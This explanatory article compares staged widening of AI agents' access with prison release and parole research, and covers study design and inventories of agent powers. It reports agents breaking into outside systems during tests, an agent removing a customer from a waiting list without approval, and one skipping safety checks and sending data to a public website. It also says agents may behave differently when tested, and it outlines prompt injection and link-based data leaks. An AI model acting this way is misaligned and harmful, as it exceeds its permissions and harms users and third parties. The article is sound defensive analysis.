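# Widening an AI agent's access in stages, from sandbox to open internet: lessons from prison release and parole

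## What it means to release an AI agent in stages

In a staged release, an operator widens an AI agent's access in steps. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many actions by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. The operator first runs it in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment where its actions cannot affect real systems or people, and may eventually give it access to the open internet. At each stage, the operator sets what the agent can do and how closely it is supervised, and keeps both fixed until deciding to widen or narrow the agent's access. Prisons have long released people in a similar way, through day jobs, supervised houses and parole, and researchers have tested some of these arrangements in experiments.

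The question became pressing in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models, while being tested, had caused a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic, another leading developer, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice to work out first how much autonomy a system needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

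### How an agent works

A chatbot answers and stops, whereas an agent runs in a loop in which the model plans, acts, reads the result and adjusts the plan, repeating until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files an employee's expenses from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo of a receipt, picks out the vendor and amount, chooses a category and submits the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent works out what to do without a script. It doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, then continues with what it finds there.

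Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and limits the model works under, such as a rule never to file a claim without confirmation. The tools are the services the agent can use, and the environment is the machine and network it runs on, including the files and websites it can reach. Most tools also require credentials, such as passwords, keys or access tokens, which prove to another system that the agent is authorized.

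A small flaw can do more damage when an agent holds broad credentials. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker then rewrites contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

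The loss in that story would have been much the same with a brilliant model or a mediocre one, because it depended on the agent's affordances. An affordance is something the agent is able to do in its surroundings, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent write anywhere in the file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The company never meant to allow the deletion of evidence, but the agent's write access had made that an affordance from the first day.

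*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that policymakers can, at least for now, address risk better by focusing on an agent's affordances than on its abilities. Researchers disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control, what smaller skills make them up, and at what level they become dangerous. It is much easier to check whether an agent can send email or open a cloud account. An ability also has no effect unless the agent has a way to use it, so a model that writes very persuasive letters can't persuade anyone if it can't send them.

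### Reach and independence

An operator can separately widen what an agent can reach and how much it may do without asking. Users of Claude's desktop application, for instance, can let it read their calendar freely but require approval for each invitation it sends. Approval means a person's consent to a particular action before the agent takes it. The agent can reach the same calendar in both cases, but it has more independence when reading than when sending invitations. At the extremes, an agent in a sandbox may work all night with nobody watching, while an agent on the open internet may need approval for every click.

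Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* observes that a tight boundary around an agent lets an operator relax supervision. The company offers a closed container in which its coding agent can run without any approvals. But a boundary can't fully replace supervision, because it protects only what lies outside it.

Stix and colleagues make a related distinction between affordances and permissions. An agent may be able to open a social media site but not have permission to post there, or it may have permission to post but no way to reach the site. The first case is the main concern for someone designing a stage, because a written rule against posting leaves the affordance in place unless a technical control enforces it.

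An agent's ability is a third consideration. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil, compares an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature. Other schemes grade agents by the user's role, from operator down to observer. Under the ExxonMobil framework, a company first assesses what the agent can do and treats that as an upper limit. It then decides how much to authorise, based on the possible damage, who answers for it and whether anyone can undo it. For example, an engineer can reverse a coding agent's change to a source repository but can't take back a command already sent to a chemical plant. Because the two judgements are separate, the company can raise or lower an agent's freedom without reassessing its abilities. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at levels where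 a person still supervises the work.

*CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed evaluation scheme for agents inside companies, gives an example of a full ladder with five stages. In the first, the agent runs only in a sandbox, with no sensitive data. In the second, it may retrieve and summarise approved information but take no action. In the third, it prepares actions that a person must approve, and in the fourth, it carries out limited actions by itself within set bounds. In the fifth, it runs whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. The move from the first stage to the second widens the agent's reach, since it sees real data for the first time. The move from the third to the fourth mostly removes the need for a person's approval. An operator who widens reach and removes approval at the same time will find it harder to tell which change caused a failure.

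Stages can be less tidy in working systems. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent that helps scientists run large computing jobs. The agent can read freely and edit files inside the user's own folders, but it needs approval for every write elsewhere and every job submission. Its developers say they would let it perform a class of actions unattended, such as resubmitting repaired jobs, only if they had evidence that it does so reliably without human correction.

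### The case for staging

The six cyber agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, make the fullest official case for releasing agents in stages. They advise operators to start with restricted access, increase the agent's access and independence in phases, and keep evaluating it so that they know when to expand its scope and when to roll it back after a failure. The aim is to limit the initial risk until operators and users understand the agent's limitations. The NCSC separately gave similar advice in May 2026, recommending tightly bounded pilots with clearly defined tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

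Staged release is appealing partly because it lets an operator find mistakes while they do little harm. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. If the agent had done the same on a dummy waiting list, nobody would have been harmed, and the developer would have learned that it was liable to take this shortcut.

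The people who supervise agents learn too, and many already give an agent more freedom gradually, without any formal programme. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for beginners, which suggests that they had changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising. Some of the increase in automatic approval may only reflect users changing their settings, because the product asks for approval by default. We also can't tell from these figures whether the extra freedom was justified.

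The agencies limit how far staged access should go. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Someone can therefore support staged release and still think that most agents should never reach the final stage.

### The doubts

The most basic doubt is that an agent's behaviour in early stages may not predict its behaviour in later ones. The agencies themselves warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and that existing tests only partly capture real conditions. Anthropic reaches a related conclusion from its usage data, finding that an agent's independence in practice depends on the user and the product as well as the model, so testing before deployment cannot fully characterise it. If this is right, a clean record in the sandbox is weak grounds for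 promotion, that is, for moving the agent to a stage with more freedom. The danger is that the operator will treat that record as evidence that the agent is ready. The first stage still keeps harm small while it lasts, even if the operator learns nothing from it.

Anthropic's engineers write that the losses from not deploying agents grow as agents take on work that once needed a person or a whole team. Access that the company would have refused a year earlier had become routine. Its usage study also argues that agents get less latitude than they can handle. It compares the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, around 42 minutes, with an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The company concedes that the two numbers are not directly comparable, and a model that fails half the time is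 a weak case for less supervision. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in wider access. Still, delay does some harm, and a programme that ignores this may not survive. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to erode restrictions over time, however carefully the first ones are designed.

A third worry is that stages can reassure people without protecting them. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Users who see many approval prompts sometimes stop paying attention to them. The purchasing agent in the agencies' scenario had passed a permissions review, but the company never held another.

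### Release from prison

In *Seeking Success*, an article published by the Federalist Society, former federal prosecutors make a similar complaint about criminal justice, calling the supervision of offenders in the United States largely "a box-checking exercise".

Probation lets an offender serve all or part of a sentence in the community, often in place of prison. Parole is early release after part of a prison sentence. A parole board usually decides whether to grant it, and it tends to last for the rest of the sentence. Both carry conditions. Some apply to nearly everyone, such as keeping a job, reporting to an officer and staying in the state. A court or board may add others, such as drug treatment or electronic monitoring. A technical violation is a breach of these conditions that is not a crime, such as a missed appointment. Revocation ends the conditional release and returns the person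 to custody.

Several arrangements fall between prison and full release. Under work release, a prisoner leaves for a job and returns after work. A furlough is a short leave. A halfway house is a supervised residence for people on their way out of prison, and home confinement keeps a person at home under supervision.

Recidivism is a return to crime after release, and its measured rate depends on what is counted. The Hamilton Project's *Graduated Reintegration* (2016) reports that police rearrested 77 percent of state prisoners within about five years of their release in 2005. It also reports that half of released prisoners return to prison within three years, but that count includes people who committed only technical violations.

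The same brief describes a proposal by Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman of New York University that closely resembles a staged programme for agents. They argue that ordinary release moves people too abruptly from complete supervision to complete autonomy. Of the prisoners released in 2005, 43 percent were arrested again within a year. In Washington State between 1999 and 2003, people in their first two weeks after release died at about twelve times the rate of those still in prison, mostly from drug overdoses. Hawken and Kleiman would release selected prisoners early into assigned flats, with electronic tracking, drug tests, limits on visitors and cash, and perhaps a curfew from six in the evening to seven in the morning. Good conduct would earn a later curfew. A breach would bring an earlier curfew or a weekend indoors, and only a new crime, flight or deliberate and repeated defiance would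 mean a return to prison. They also wanted to expand the programme in stages, starting with five participants to see whether the arrangements worked, then thirty, then a larger trial. Much of the design had been tried in pieces, but the combination was new, so the case for gradual release was still unproven.

The main reason to consult research on prison release and parole is its stronger evidence. Some studies assigned people to a form of supervision at random, so the groups were alike at the outset and later differences between them could reasonably be attributed to the programme. The results have not always supported established practice. *Seeking Success*, written by campaigners for reform, cites randomised studies of closely supervised parolees in which jailing people for violations did not make them more likely to complete their supervision. It also cites a leading review that found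 essentially no effect of supervision, as currently practised, on recidivism, as well as evidence that intensive supervision of high-risk people can reduce reoffending by up to a third. Who is supervised, and how, seems to matter much more than simply having steps.

Some of this may not carry over to software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that governance designed for people does not always translate to autonomous agents. For example, a developer can replace the model inside an agent between stages, whereas a parolee remains the same person throughout. Anthropic notes that a single model generation can meaningfully change what agents are able to do.

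## How to read the evidence from prisons and parole

A staged programme can have few recorded failures even if its stages achieve nothing. Its participants may have been unlikely to reoffend anyway, or its evaluators may have left out people who dropped out. The programme may also have reduced how much reoffending the authorities noticed without reducing reoffending itself. Prison researchers have run into all of these problems, and a company that reviews its own agents can too.

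### Choosing good risks

The one-year reoffending rate may be 15 percent for first-time probationers, while the rate for people leaving state prisons usually exceeds 50 percent, according to John Jay College Research and Evaluation Center's *Recidivism Reconsidered* (2018). The two groups had different prospects from the start, so the gap doesn't mean that probation is three times as effective as prison. A difference that comes from how participants were chosen, rather than from the programme, is called a selection effect.

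Studies of parole are especially prone to selection bias, because parole boards exist to pick people who seem unlikely to reoffend. *Does Parole Work?* (Solomon, Kachnowski and Bhati, 2005) studied people who left prison in 14 American states in 1994. Within two years, police had rearrested 62 percent of those who had served their full sentences and left without supervision, and 54 percent of those whom a board had chosen to release under supervision. The difference looks like a modest success for parole.

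But many other prisoners had left on a date fixed by law, without a board judging them ready, and then lived under much the same supervision as those a board had chosen to release. Police rearrested 61 percent of those released on a fixed date, so supervision without selection had almost no advantage over no supervision. After Solomon and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age, offence and criminal record, the prisoners chosen by boards still did better than the other two groups, but by only four percentage points. Even that gap may not be due to supervision, since boards also considered prisoners' attitude and motivation, which the data did not cover. In an older Canadian study that Solomon and colleagues describe, police rearrested 44 percent of parolees and 68 percent of other released prisoners, but the gap almost disappeared once the researcher adjusted for how boards selected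 parolees.

Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. Officials tend to send people who lack family support or a stable home to halfway houses, as the economist Logan Lee explained in *Episode 24* (2020) of Probable Causation, a podcast about research on crime. Those people would be more likely to return to prison wherever they were sent.

A company could easily make the same mistake with agents. Suppose it gives wider access to its invoice-sorting agents but keeps its server-administration agents in a sandbox. A year later, the agents with wider access have a good record. The stages may have helped, or sorting invoices may be safer work than administering servers.

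### Letting chance decide

Random assignment deals with selection because nobody chooses who goes into which group. Chance spreads motivation, family support and every other quality roughly evenly between the groups, including qualities nobody thought to measure.

*An Evaluation of Intensive Probation in California* (Petersilia and Turner, 1991) notes that American programmes of closely supervised probation had reported rearrest rates below 10 percent, but that most of them admitted only property offenders with slight records. It reports a trial in three California counties, where probation staff decided who was eligible for a new programme of this kind. Researchers at RAND, an independent research organisation, then gave each eligible person the next assignment on a list drawn up in advance, either to the programme or to a comparison group, so staff could not steer promising cases into the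 programme. The researchers excluded the few cases, fewer than ten in all, in which a judge insisted on a placement. The two groups were alike at the outset, and closer supervision did not significantly reduce arrest rates.

Officials often refuse to assign people at random, but sometimes an ordinary procedure does it for them. Iowa's prisons assign each new prisoner a case manager by rotation. Near the end of the sentence, the case manager recommends either a halfway house or ordinary parole, and the parole board accepts more than 93 percent of these recommendations. Some case managers send about 24 percent of their prisoners to halfway houses and others about 50 percent. Chance determines which case manager a prisoner gets, so *Halfway Home?* (Lee, 2023) could compare prisoners whose case managers sent more people to halfway houses with those whose case managers sent fewer. It found no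 evidence that the houses reduced reimprisonment.

Lee acknowledges that the method covers only borderline prisoners, whom some case managers would send to a halfway house and others would not. It can't show how halfway houses affect people whom every case manager would send there. Its reliability also depends on how strongly the case manager a prisoner happens to get affects where that prisoner ends up. Niskanen Center's *What Is Gold Standard Evidence Anyway* describes an analysis of published research in which studies of this type were less reliable than randomised trials, mainly when that influence was weak.

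Some companies may already have what they need for such a study. If people take turns approving an agent's actions, and some are much stricter than others, the company can compare the outcomes of similar requests that went to strict and lenient reviewers. As in Iowa, it would learn only about the requests on which reviewers disagree.

### Counting everyone who started

Random assignment does not help if the evaluator later discards part of a group. What Works' *Evaluation* of Florida work release, a review of a 1984 dissertation, gives an example from men who left Florida's prisons in the spring of 1978. Of the 690 men who had taken part in work release, 458 had completed it. The 690, including those who had not completed it, were no less likely to be rearrested over two years than about 520 men who had not taken part. They were also no more successful at finding work over five quarters,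 after an adjustment for men who left prison with a job from the programme.

The programme appeared to affect employment only when the analysis left out the 232 men who had not completed it. What Works calls that analysis problematic because men who finish may differ from men who don't. A man who attends for months, obeys the rules and keeps a job is probably more employable than one who doesn't, whatever the programme taught him. The analysis compared only men who had finished with a comparison group that still included both kinds of men.

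The same error could make a staged schedule for agents look more effective than it is. Suppose a company builds 100 agents for various jobs, and 10 of them will cause a failure whatever the schedule. Six of those fail in the early stages, and the company withdraws them, along with 14 others that have minor faults. Of the 80 agents that reach the last stage, 4 fail. Someone who looked only at the last stage would find a failure rate of 5 percent and might conclude that the stages had cut it by half. In fact, 10 of the 100 agents failed, as they would have without any stages. If the early failures happened in a sandbox and harmed nobody, the schedule did some good, but the last-stage failure rate can't show that either.

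A fair comparison of two release schedules includes everyone who started on either one, even those who dropped out. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. For AI agents, it means counting tasks that a monitor stopped or a person took over, as well as agents that the company sent back to an earlier stage.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Parole can look effective or ineffective depending on how researchers define recidivism. Ostermann, Salerno and Hyatt (2015), in *How Different Operationalizations of Recidivism Impact Conclusions of Effectiveness of Parole Supervision*, applied ten definitions to 12,132 people who left prison in 2008, some to parole and some without supervision. Whether parole looked effective depended in large part on whether the definition included technical violations.

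Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Parole in New Jersey* (2013), for which Ostermann did the analysis, shows how large the difference can be. Pew adjusted for risk and found that 25 percent of parolees returned to prison for new crimes within three years, compared with 39 percent of people who had served their full sentences. When Pew added returns for technical violations, the figures became 38 and 39 percent. More than a fifth of the parolees went back to prison for breaking a condition of release, and none of those revocations included an arrest.

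The Pew Charitable Trusts conclude that supervision reduces crime. They may be right, but selection could explain part of the gap between parolees and prisoners released without supervision. Pew adjusted for factors such as age, offence, time served and criminal history, but the state's parole board also sees a psychological evaluation of each prisoner, according to the New Jersey Department of Corrections' *Release Outcome 2008*. Pew also point out that 48 percent of the parolees whom police rearrested had already left supervision. That is weak evidence unless we know how much of the three-year follow-up parolees spent unsupervised. If it was about half, we would expect roughly this percentage even if supervision had no effect.

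A change in Illinois law provides a cleaner test. In December 2022, the state cut supervision after prison from twelve months to six for people convicted of less serious felonies, while many people convicted of more serious ones still had twelve months. In *The Impacts of Parole Supervision*, Brinkman, Jordan and Neal (2026) compared how outcomes changed in the two groups, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. The share who returned to prison within a year fell from 22.2 to 15.2 percent in the group with shorter supervision and rose from 20.6 to 22.4 percent in the other. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate that the reform cut returns by about 10 percentage points. Almost all of the reduction came from fewer technical revocations, and returns for new crimes barely changed.

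Returns to prison can be misleading on their own. People given six more months of supervision returned more often, but the new-crime figures suggest this was because they had six more months in which to break a rule, not because they had become more dangerous.

Not every study finds that supervision leaves crime unchanged. Brinkman and colleagues study a North Carolina reform that introduced nine months of supervision for people who would previously have had none. Returns to prison within a year rose by 15 percentage points overall, but returns for new convictions fell. The reform failed if judged by total returns but had some success in reducing new convictions.

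Supervision affects how much misconduct is detected as well as how people behave. An officer who tests people for drugs every week will find more drug use than one who never does, and police may be more likely to notice a crime by someone under supervision. Yahner, Visher and Solomon (2008), in *Returning Home on Parole*, partly avoided this problem by asking former prisoners in three states about their own crimes. Parole had almost no effect on the crimes they reported or on rearrest, but it made a return to prison more likely, mostly for technical violations. Closer supervision doesn't always distort the figures, however. In the California trial, Petersilia and Turner found that people with more supervision contacts had no more recorded violations or arrests than others in the same group.

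Ignoring technical violations altogether is risky because they sometimes conceal crimes. Of more than 265,000 technical violations in California in 2003 and 2004, only 35 percent were purely non-criminal, according to the National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022). The rest involved conduct that allegedly broke the state's criminal code. In Illinois, Brinkman's team checked later prison records and counted a technical revocation as a new crime if they found a new sentence linked to it. Doleac and LaForest (2022) consider it unclear whether non-criminal violations predict later crimes.

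For agents, a failure means real harm or a serious unauthorised act, and a company should count harmless rule-breaking separately. Someone has to read the logs to tell the two apart, because both could trigger the same automatic alert. For example, an agent that fetches a file outside its permitted folder may have made a trivial slip or exposed a customer's records.

In a staged schedule, agents usually get less supervision as they advance, so a late stage may have fewer recorded failures only because fewer people are looking. A company can guard against this by having auditors examine the same share of tasks, just as thoroughly, at every stage.

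A comparison of failures also needs to account for how much opportunity each agent had to fail. A probationer who spends half the year in jail has only half a year in which to commit crimes outside. Petersilia and Turner therefore divided each person's arrests by the days spent out of custody. In Ventura County, fewer of the closely supervised probationers had been arrested, but their arrest rate per year out of custody was not significantly lower. Similarly, an agent that waits for approval most of the day may have few failures because it does little work, so its failures should be divided by the number of tasks it attempted, preferably with separate figures for different kinds of tasks.

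### What carries over to agents

Even a sound study of parole shows only that a programme worked on people. To decide whether a similar programme would work on AI agents, a company needs to know how the original worked, and there are at least five possible mechanisms.

Confinement is the part of prison and parole that carries over best to AI agents. An agent without a network connection cannot attack a company's server, just as a prisoner cannot burgle houses in town. An operator can also confine an agent more selectively than a prison can confine a person, for example by letting it read a database but not change it. And confinement does less damage to an agent, which has no job or marriage to lose. Prison separates people from work and family, and Doleac and LaForest note that even a meeting with a parole officer can mean time off work. Brinkman and colleagues suggest that supervision might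 get in the way of a lawful life, which could help explain why crime did not rise when Illinois reduced supervision. Confinement protects others only while the boundary holds, though, and in 2026 Claude models reached real organisations' systems during tests.

Selection is strong when a company chooses between different models, or between different jobs for the same model, but weak when it chooses between copies. A parole board can release one prisoner and keep another because they are different people. A thousand copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and tools are more like one person in a thousand places. If 990 of them have clean records, promoting those 990 mostly rewards luck, because all thousand share the flaw that made the other ten fail. The company should instead find the flaw and hold back every copy until it is fixed. Copies can also fail together, as parolees rarely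 do, because a malicious web page that tricks one copy may trick every copy that reads it.

A developer can potentially learn much more about an agent than a parole board can about a prisoner. The board gets a file, perhaps an interview, and one history that it cannot rerun. The developer can record everything the agent does, give it the same task ten thousand times, and change a single detail to see whether the result changes. The agent doesn't tire or remember previous attempts. Testing on this scale can reveal a fault that would appear only once in several thousand ordinary tasks.

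Two things weaken that advantage. An agent may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The information also goes out of date when the developer changes the model, because an agent with a new model is a new subject, even if it keeps its name, job and login. Some of the old evidence may still apply, particularly evidence about the sandbox and the monitors, but the company has to check whether it does.

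The threat of revocation is a weak deterrent. If it works on people, it does so because they remember the rules, dislike prison and expect to be caught, and even for people the evidence is mixed. When North Carolina restricted probation officials' power to imprison people for technical violations, arrests rose slightly, according to a study that Brinkman and colleagues describe. Their own study in Illinois found no rise in crime. Solomon's team suspects that the threat may not deter people with long and serious records.

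Many agents begin each task with no memory of the last one, so if an operator demotes such an agent on Monday, it does not know this on Tuesday. The operator can write a warning into the agent's instructions, but the agent is then following or ignoring an instruction, not learning from a penalty. Retraining the model may well make the behaviour less likely, but it changes the agent, so the developer has to test it again. Demotion is still worth having because it confines the agent by taking away access, but an operator should not expect it to improve the conduct of an agent that cannot remember it.

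The argument for gradual adjustment hardly applies to AI agents. Part of the case for halfway houses is that people need time to find a home, get used to a job and practise living under less control. In Iowa, residents who are close to leaving spend weekends away, and staff help them look for housing and work. An agent's model does not normally change while it works, so after three months in a stage it is no better prepared for the next one than it was on the first day, unless it keeps notes or its developer retrains it. Waiting can still be worthwhile, because the people around the agent can use the time to learn where it goes wrong, repair its tools and tighten its permissions. But requiring an agent to spend 90 days in each stage achieves little if it handles only a few easy tasks in that time. A rule based on the number and variety of tasks would be better.

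A company can rely on confinement and repeated testing, but it has little reason to expect that fearing demotion or getting used to freedom will make an agent behave better.

### Comparing two schedules

A company that runs agents on a large scale can add to the evidence from prisons by comparing two schedules directly. For example, one schedule could require a person to approve every outside action for the first month, and the other only for the first week. Someone outside the team that runs the agents would assign each new deployment to a schedule at random. Auditors who don't know which schedule a deployment is on would then look for failures in the same way under both, and count every task the agents began.

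The main difficulty is size. Researchers commonly design a trial so that it has a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists, in either direction, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent tasks needed under each schedule is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

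The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent standards. For failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the sum in square brackets is 0.0149 and the squared difference is 0.000025. The answer is about 4,700 tasks under each schedule. The requirement grows quickly as failures become rarer:

| Failure rates to tell apart | Tasks under each schedule | Failures to expect |
|---|---|---|
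| 10% and 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 470,000 | 47 and 24 |

Trials in criminal justice can be much smaller because reoffending is so common. To detect a fall from 50 to 40 percent, researchers need only about 390 people in each group. Some trials have still been too small. On Probable Causation, Lee described a 1977 experiment with fewer than 300 participants that randomly assigned people to residential housing and found no effect. If half of them would have reoffended anyway, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a fall to about 34 percent or lower, so it could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

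The figures in the table also assume that tasks are independent, but agents' tasks often aren't. Ten requests from the same customer may involve the same website, the same files and the same trap. If tasks come in groups of ten and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many tasks, or about 8,900 under each schedule instead of 4,700. If the company randomizes by deployment, each deployment may contribute hundreds of related tasks, and the increase could be far greater. Adding more copies of the agent does not solve this if they all do similar work, so the company needs more customers and more kinds of task.

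The trial also needs to finish before the model changes. If a developer replaces the model halfway through, the results describe two different agents, and the company may not have enough data on either. At 200 independent tasks a day, split evenly between the schedules, the trial with 4,700 tasks per schedule would take 47 days, and the one with 470,000 would take almost thirteen years.

The last column of the table shows a more serious obstacle. However rare failures are, the company must expect about 70 of them before it can tell which schedule is safer. That many misdirected refunds may be acceptable, but that many wiped databases or break-ins at other companies would not be. For failures that harmful, the company would have to compare the schedules in a sandbox, where it can repeat tasks cheaply and nobody gets hurt. The result would be useful only if the agent behaves in much the same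 way outside the sandbox.

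## Listing an agent's powers and putting them in order

A company has to decide what each stage will contain before it can compare two release schedules. It can start by listing the agent's powers, including those nobody meant to allow. It can then sort them by danger and grant the least dangerous first.

Suppose a firm of 200 people wants an agent to order its office supplies. At present an employee checks the cupboards, compares prices, emails suppliers and places orders worth about £4,000 a month. To do the same job, the agent would need the stock list, an email account, access to the suppliers' websites and a login to the finance system.

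### Making the list

It is safer to list the effects an agent could have, such as paying a supplier, than to list only its tools. A login to the finance system that lets the agent record an invoice may also let it change the bank account into which the firm pays a supplier. It is also safer to list every way the agent could cause each effect, including through saved passwords, shared folders and other agents it can ask for help.

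An agent may still be able to take an action through one tool after a firm has blocked it in another. Microsoft found this with an agent that investigates and repairs faults in cloud computing systems. Its *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026) also reports that an outside tool could quietly start doing more after the company had connected it. A firm therefore has to test its list of the agent's powers by attempting the forbidden actions, and test again whenever a tool changes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends such attempts before deployment.

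IMDA also points out that some agents work through an ordinary computer and browser, so they can do anything a person could do by clicking and typing. Nobody can list everything such an agent could do, but the firm can list the accounts the browser is logged in to and the sites it can reach, and cut both until the list is manageable.

Four questions help to sort the entries. How far does the action reach? Can anyone undo it? What would the worst plausible outcome cost? And could an outsider have written what the agent reads before it acts? The last question matters because of prompt injection, in which an agent takes text in a web page, file or message as an instruction. For the supplies agent, part of the list might look like this:

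| What the agent could do | Reach | Can the firm undo it? | Worst plausible outcome | Can outsiders write what the agent reads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stock list | The firm's own records | Nothing changes | It misreads a figure | No |
| Open a supplier's web page | One outside company | No, if the request gives something away | The supplier learns the firm's plans | Yes, on the page |
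| Place an order | The firm's money | Usually, until dispatch | A bill for thousands of pounds | Yes, in product descriptions |
| Email a supplier | Outside companies | No | An unwanted contract or leaked prices | Yes, in earlier emails |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every payment to that supplier | Rarely, once money has moved | £60,000 paid to a fraudster | Yes, in a forged email |

Nobody at the firm meant the agent to have the last of these powers. It came with the login for recording invoices, and the firm should remove it before going any further.

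The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend a similar sorting, by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest of these to judge for a new agent. Suppose the agent orders the wrong toner 2 percent of the time, costing £40 each time, and one in 10,000 forged emails gets it to change a supplier's bank details, costing £60,000. The average loss is 80 pence per toner order and £6 per forged email. But if the firm tested the agent on 1,000 forged emails, it would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. A fraudster who found wording that worked would also reuse it, so the failure rate could rise suddenly. The worst outcome and the exposure to hostile text should therefore have their own columns, and a good mark in one column shouldn't cancel a bad mark in another.

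IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells business automation, did this kind of sorting before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60 percent of requests by itself, including password resets and access requests. It diagnoses another 30 percent but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, such as security changes.

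The method is sensible, but Dayos's score for password resets and access requests looks doubtful because it treats them as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but can't make that person forget the files or give back copies of them. A firm should consider whether it can undo an action's consequences as well as the change to the setting.

### Powers that combine

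An agent can do harm by combining two powers that each look safe alone. Microsoft's engineers describe four failures by their cloud agent, none involving an attacker.

In an early test, the agent's temporary login expired. The agent worked out how to get a new credential, got a researcher to complete the sign-in, and stored the result for later use. Another time, it had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free public website that could read it. In a third case, it found a customer's credential while investigating a problem, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. In a fourth, the agent had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting down a machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead anyway because the situation resembled one it remembered.

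Microsoft does not report how many tasks the agent completed without trouble, so these cases show what can happen but not how often. They are still useful for making an inventory. Reading an alert or visiting a public website is harmless on its own, but together they let the agent send a customer's data to a stranger. Memory made two of the failures worse by carrying something from one task into another. A firm that lists only what the agent can do within a single task will miss such cases.

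The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. Checking every sequence is hopeless, since even 20 affordances make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A firm can narrow the search by marking each affordance that does any of the following:

- brings in private information
- brings in text that outsiders can write
- sends something out or changes something

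An agent with private information and a way to send it out can leak it by mistake. An agent that reads outsiders' text and can change things may end up following an outsider's instructions. If an agent has private information, reads outsiders' text and can send messages, a stranger can tell it what to leak and where to send it. The job the firm wants the supplies agent to do requires all three powers, because the agent has to see the firm's negotiated prices, read suppliers' emails and answer them.

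For complicated systems, IMDA recommends a more thorough version of this exercise called taint tracing, in which security specialists map every workflow and follow untrusted data through it to see where it could end up. Some companies instead block whole classes of combinations. IMDA reports that the drug company MSD keeps the AI features of purchased software inside that software by default, because vendors test their agents within their own products and may never have tested them across products.

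### How reading can leak

An agent that reads a web page has to send a request to somebody else's computer, and the request can carry information. This makes reading the web riskier than reading a database. People often treat reading as safe, which is mostly right for a database, because an agent that can only read a stock list can't corrupt it.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how opening a link can leak data. A web address can contain extra text after the name of the site, and sites commonly record the full addresses that visitors request. An attacker could plant instructions that lead the supplies agent to open an address ending in the price the firm pays for paper, then read the price in the site's records. This could happen without the agent buying anything, writing anything or filling in a form. The user might not notice, because software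 can make such a request in the background when it loads an image or previews a link.

An allowlist, the list of the only sites or services an agent may reach, gives only partial protection. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a link that begins at an approved site can end at an attacker's. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. Its agents open a page automatically only if a separate program, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

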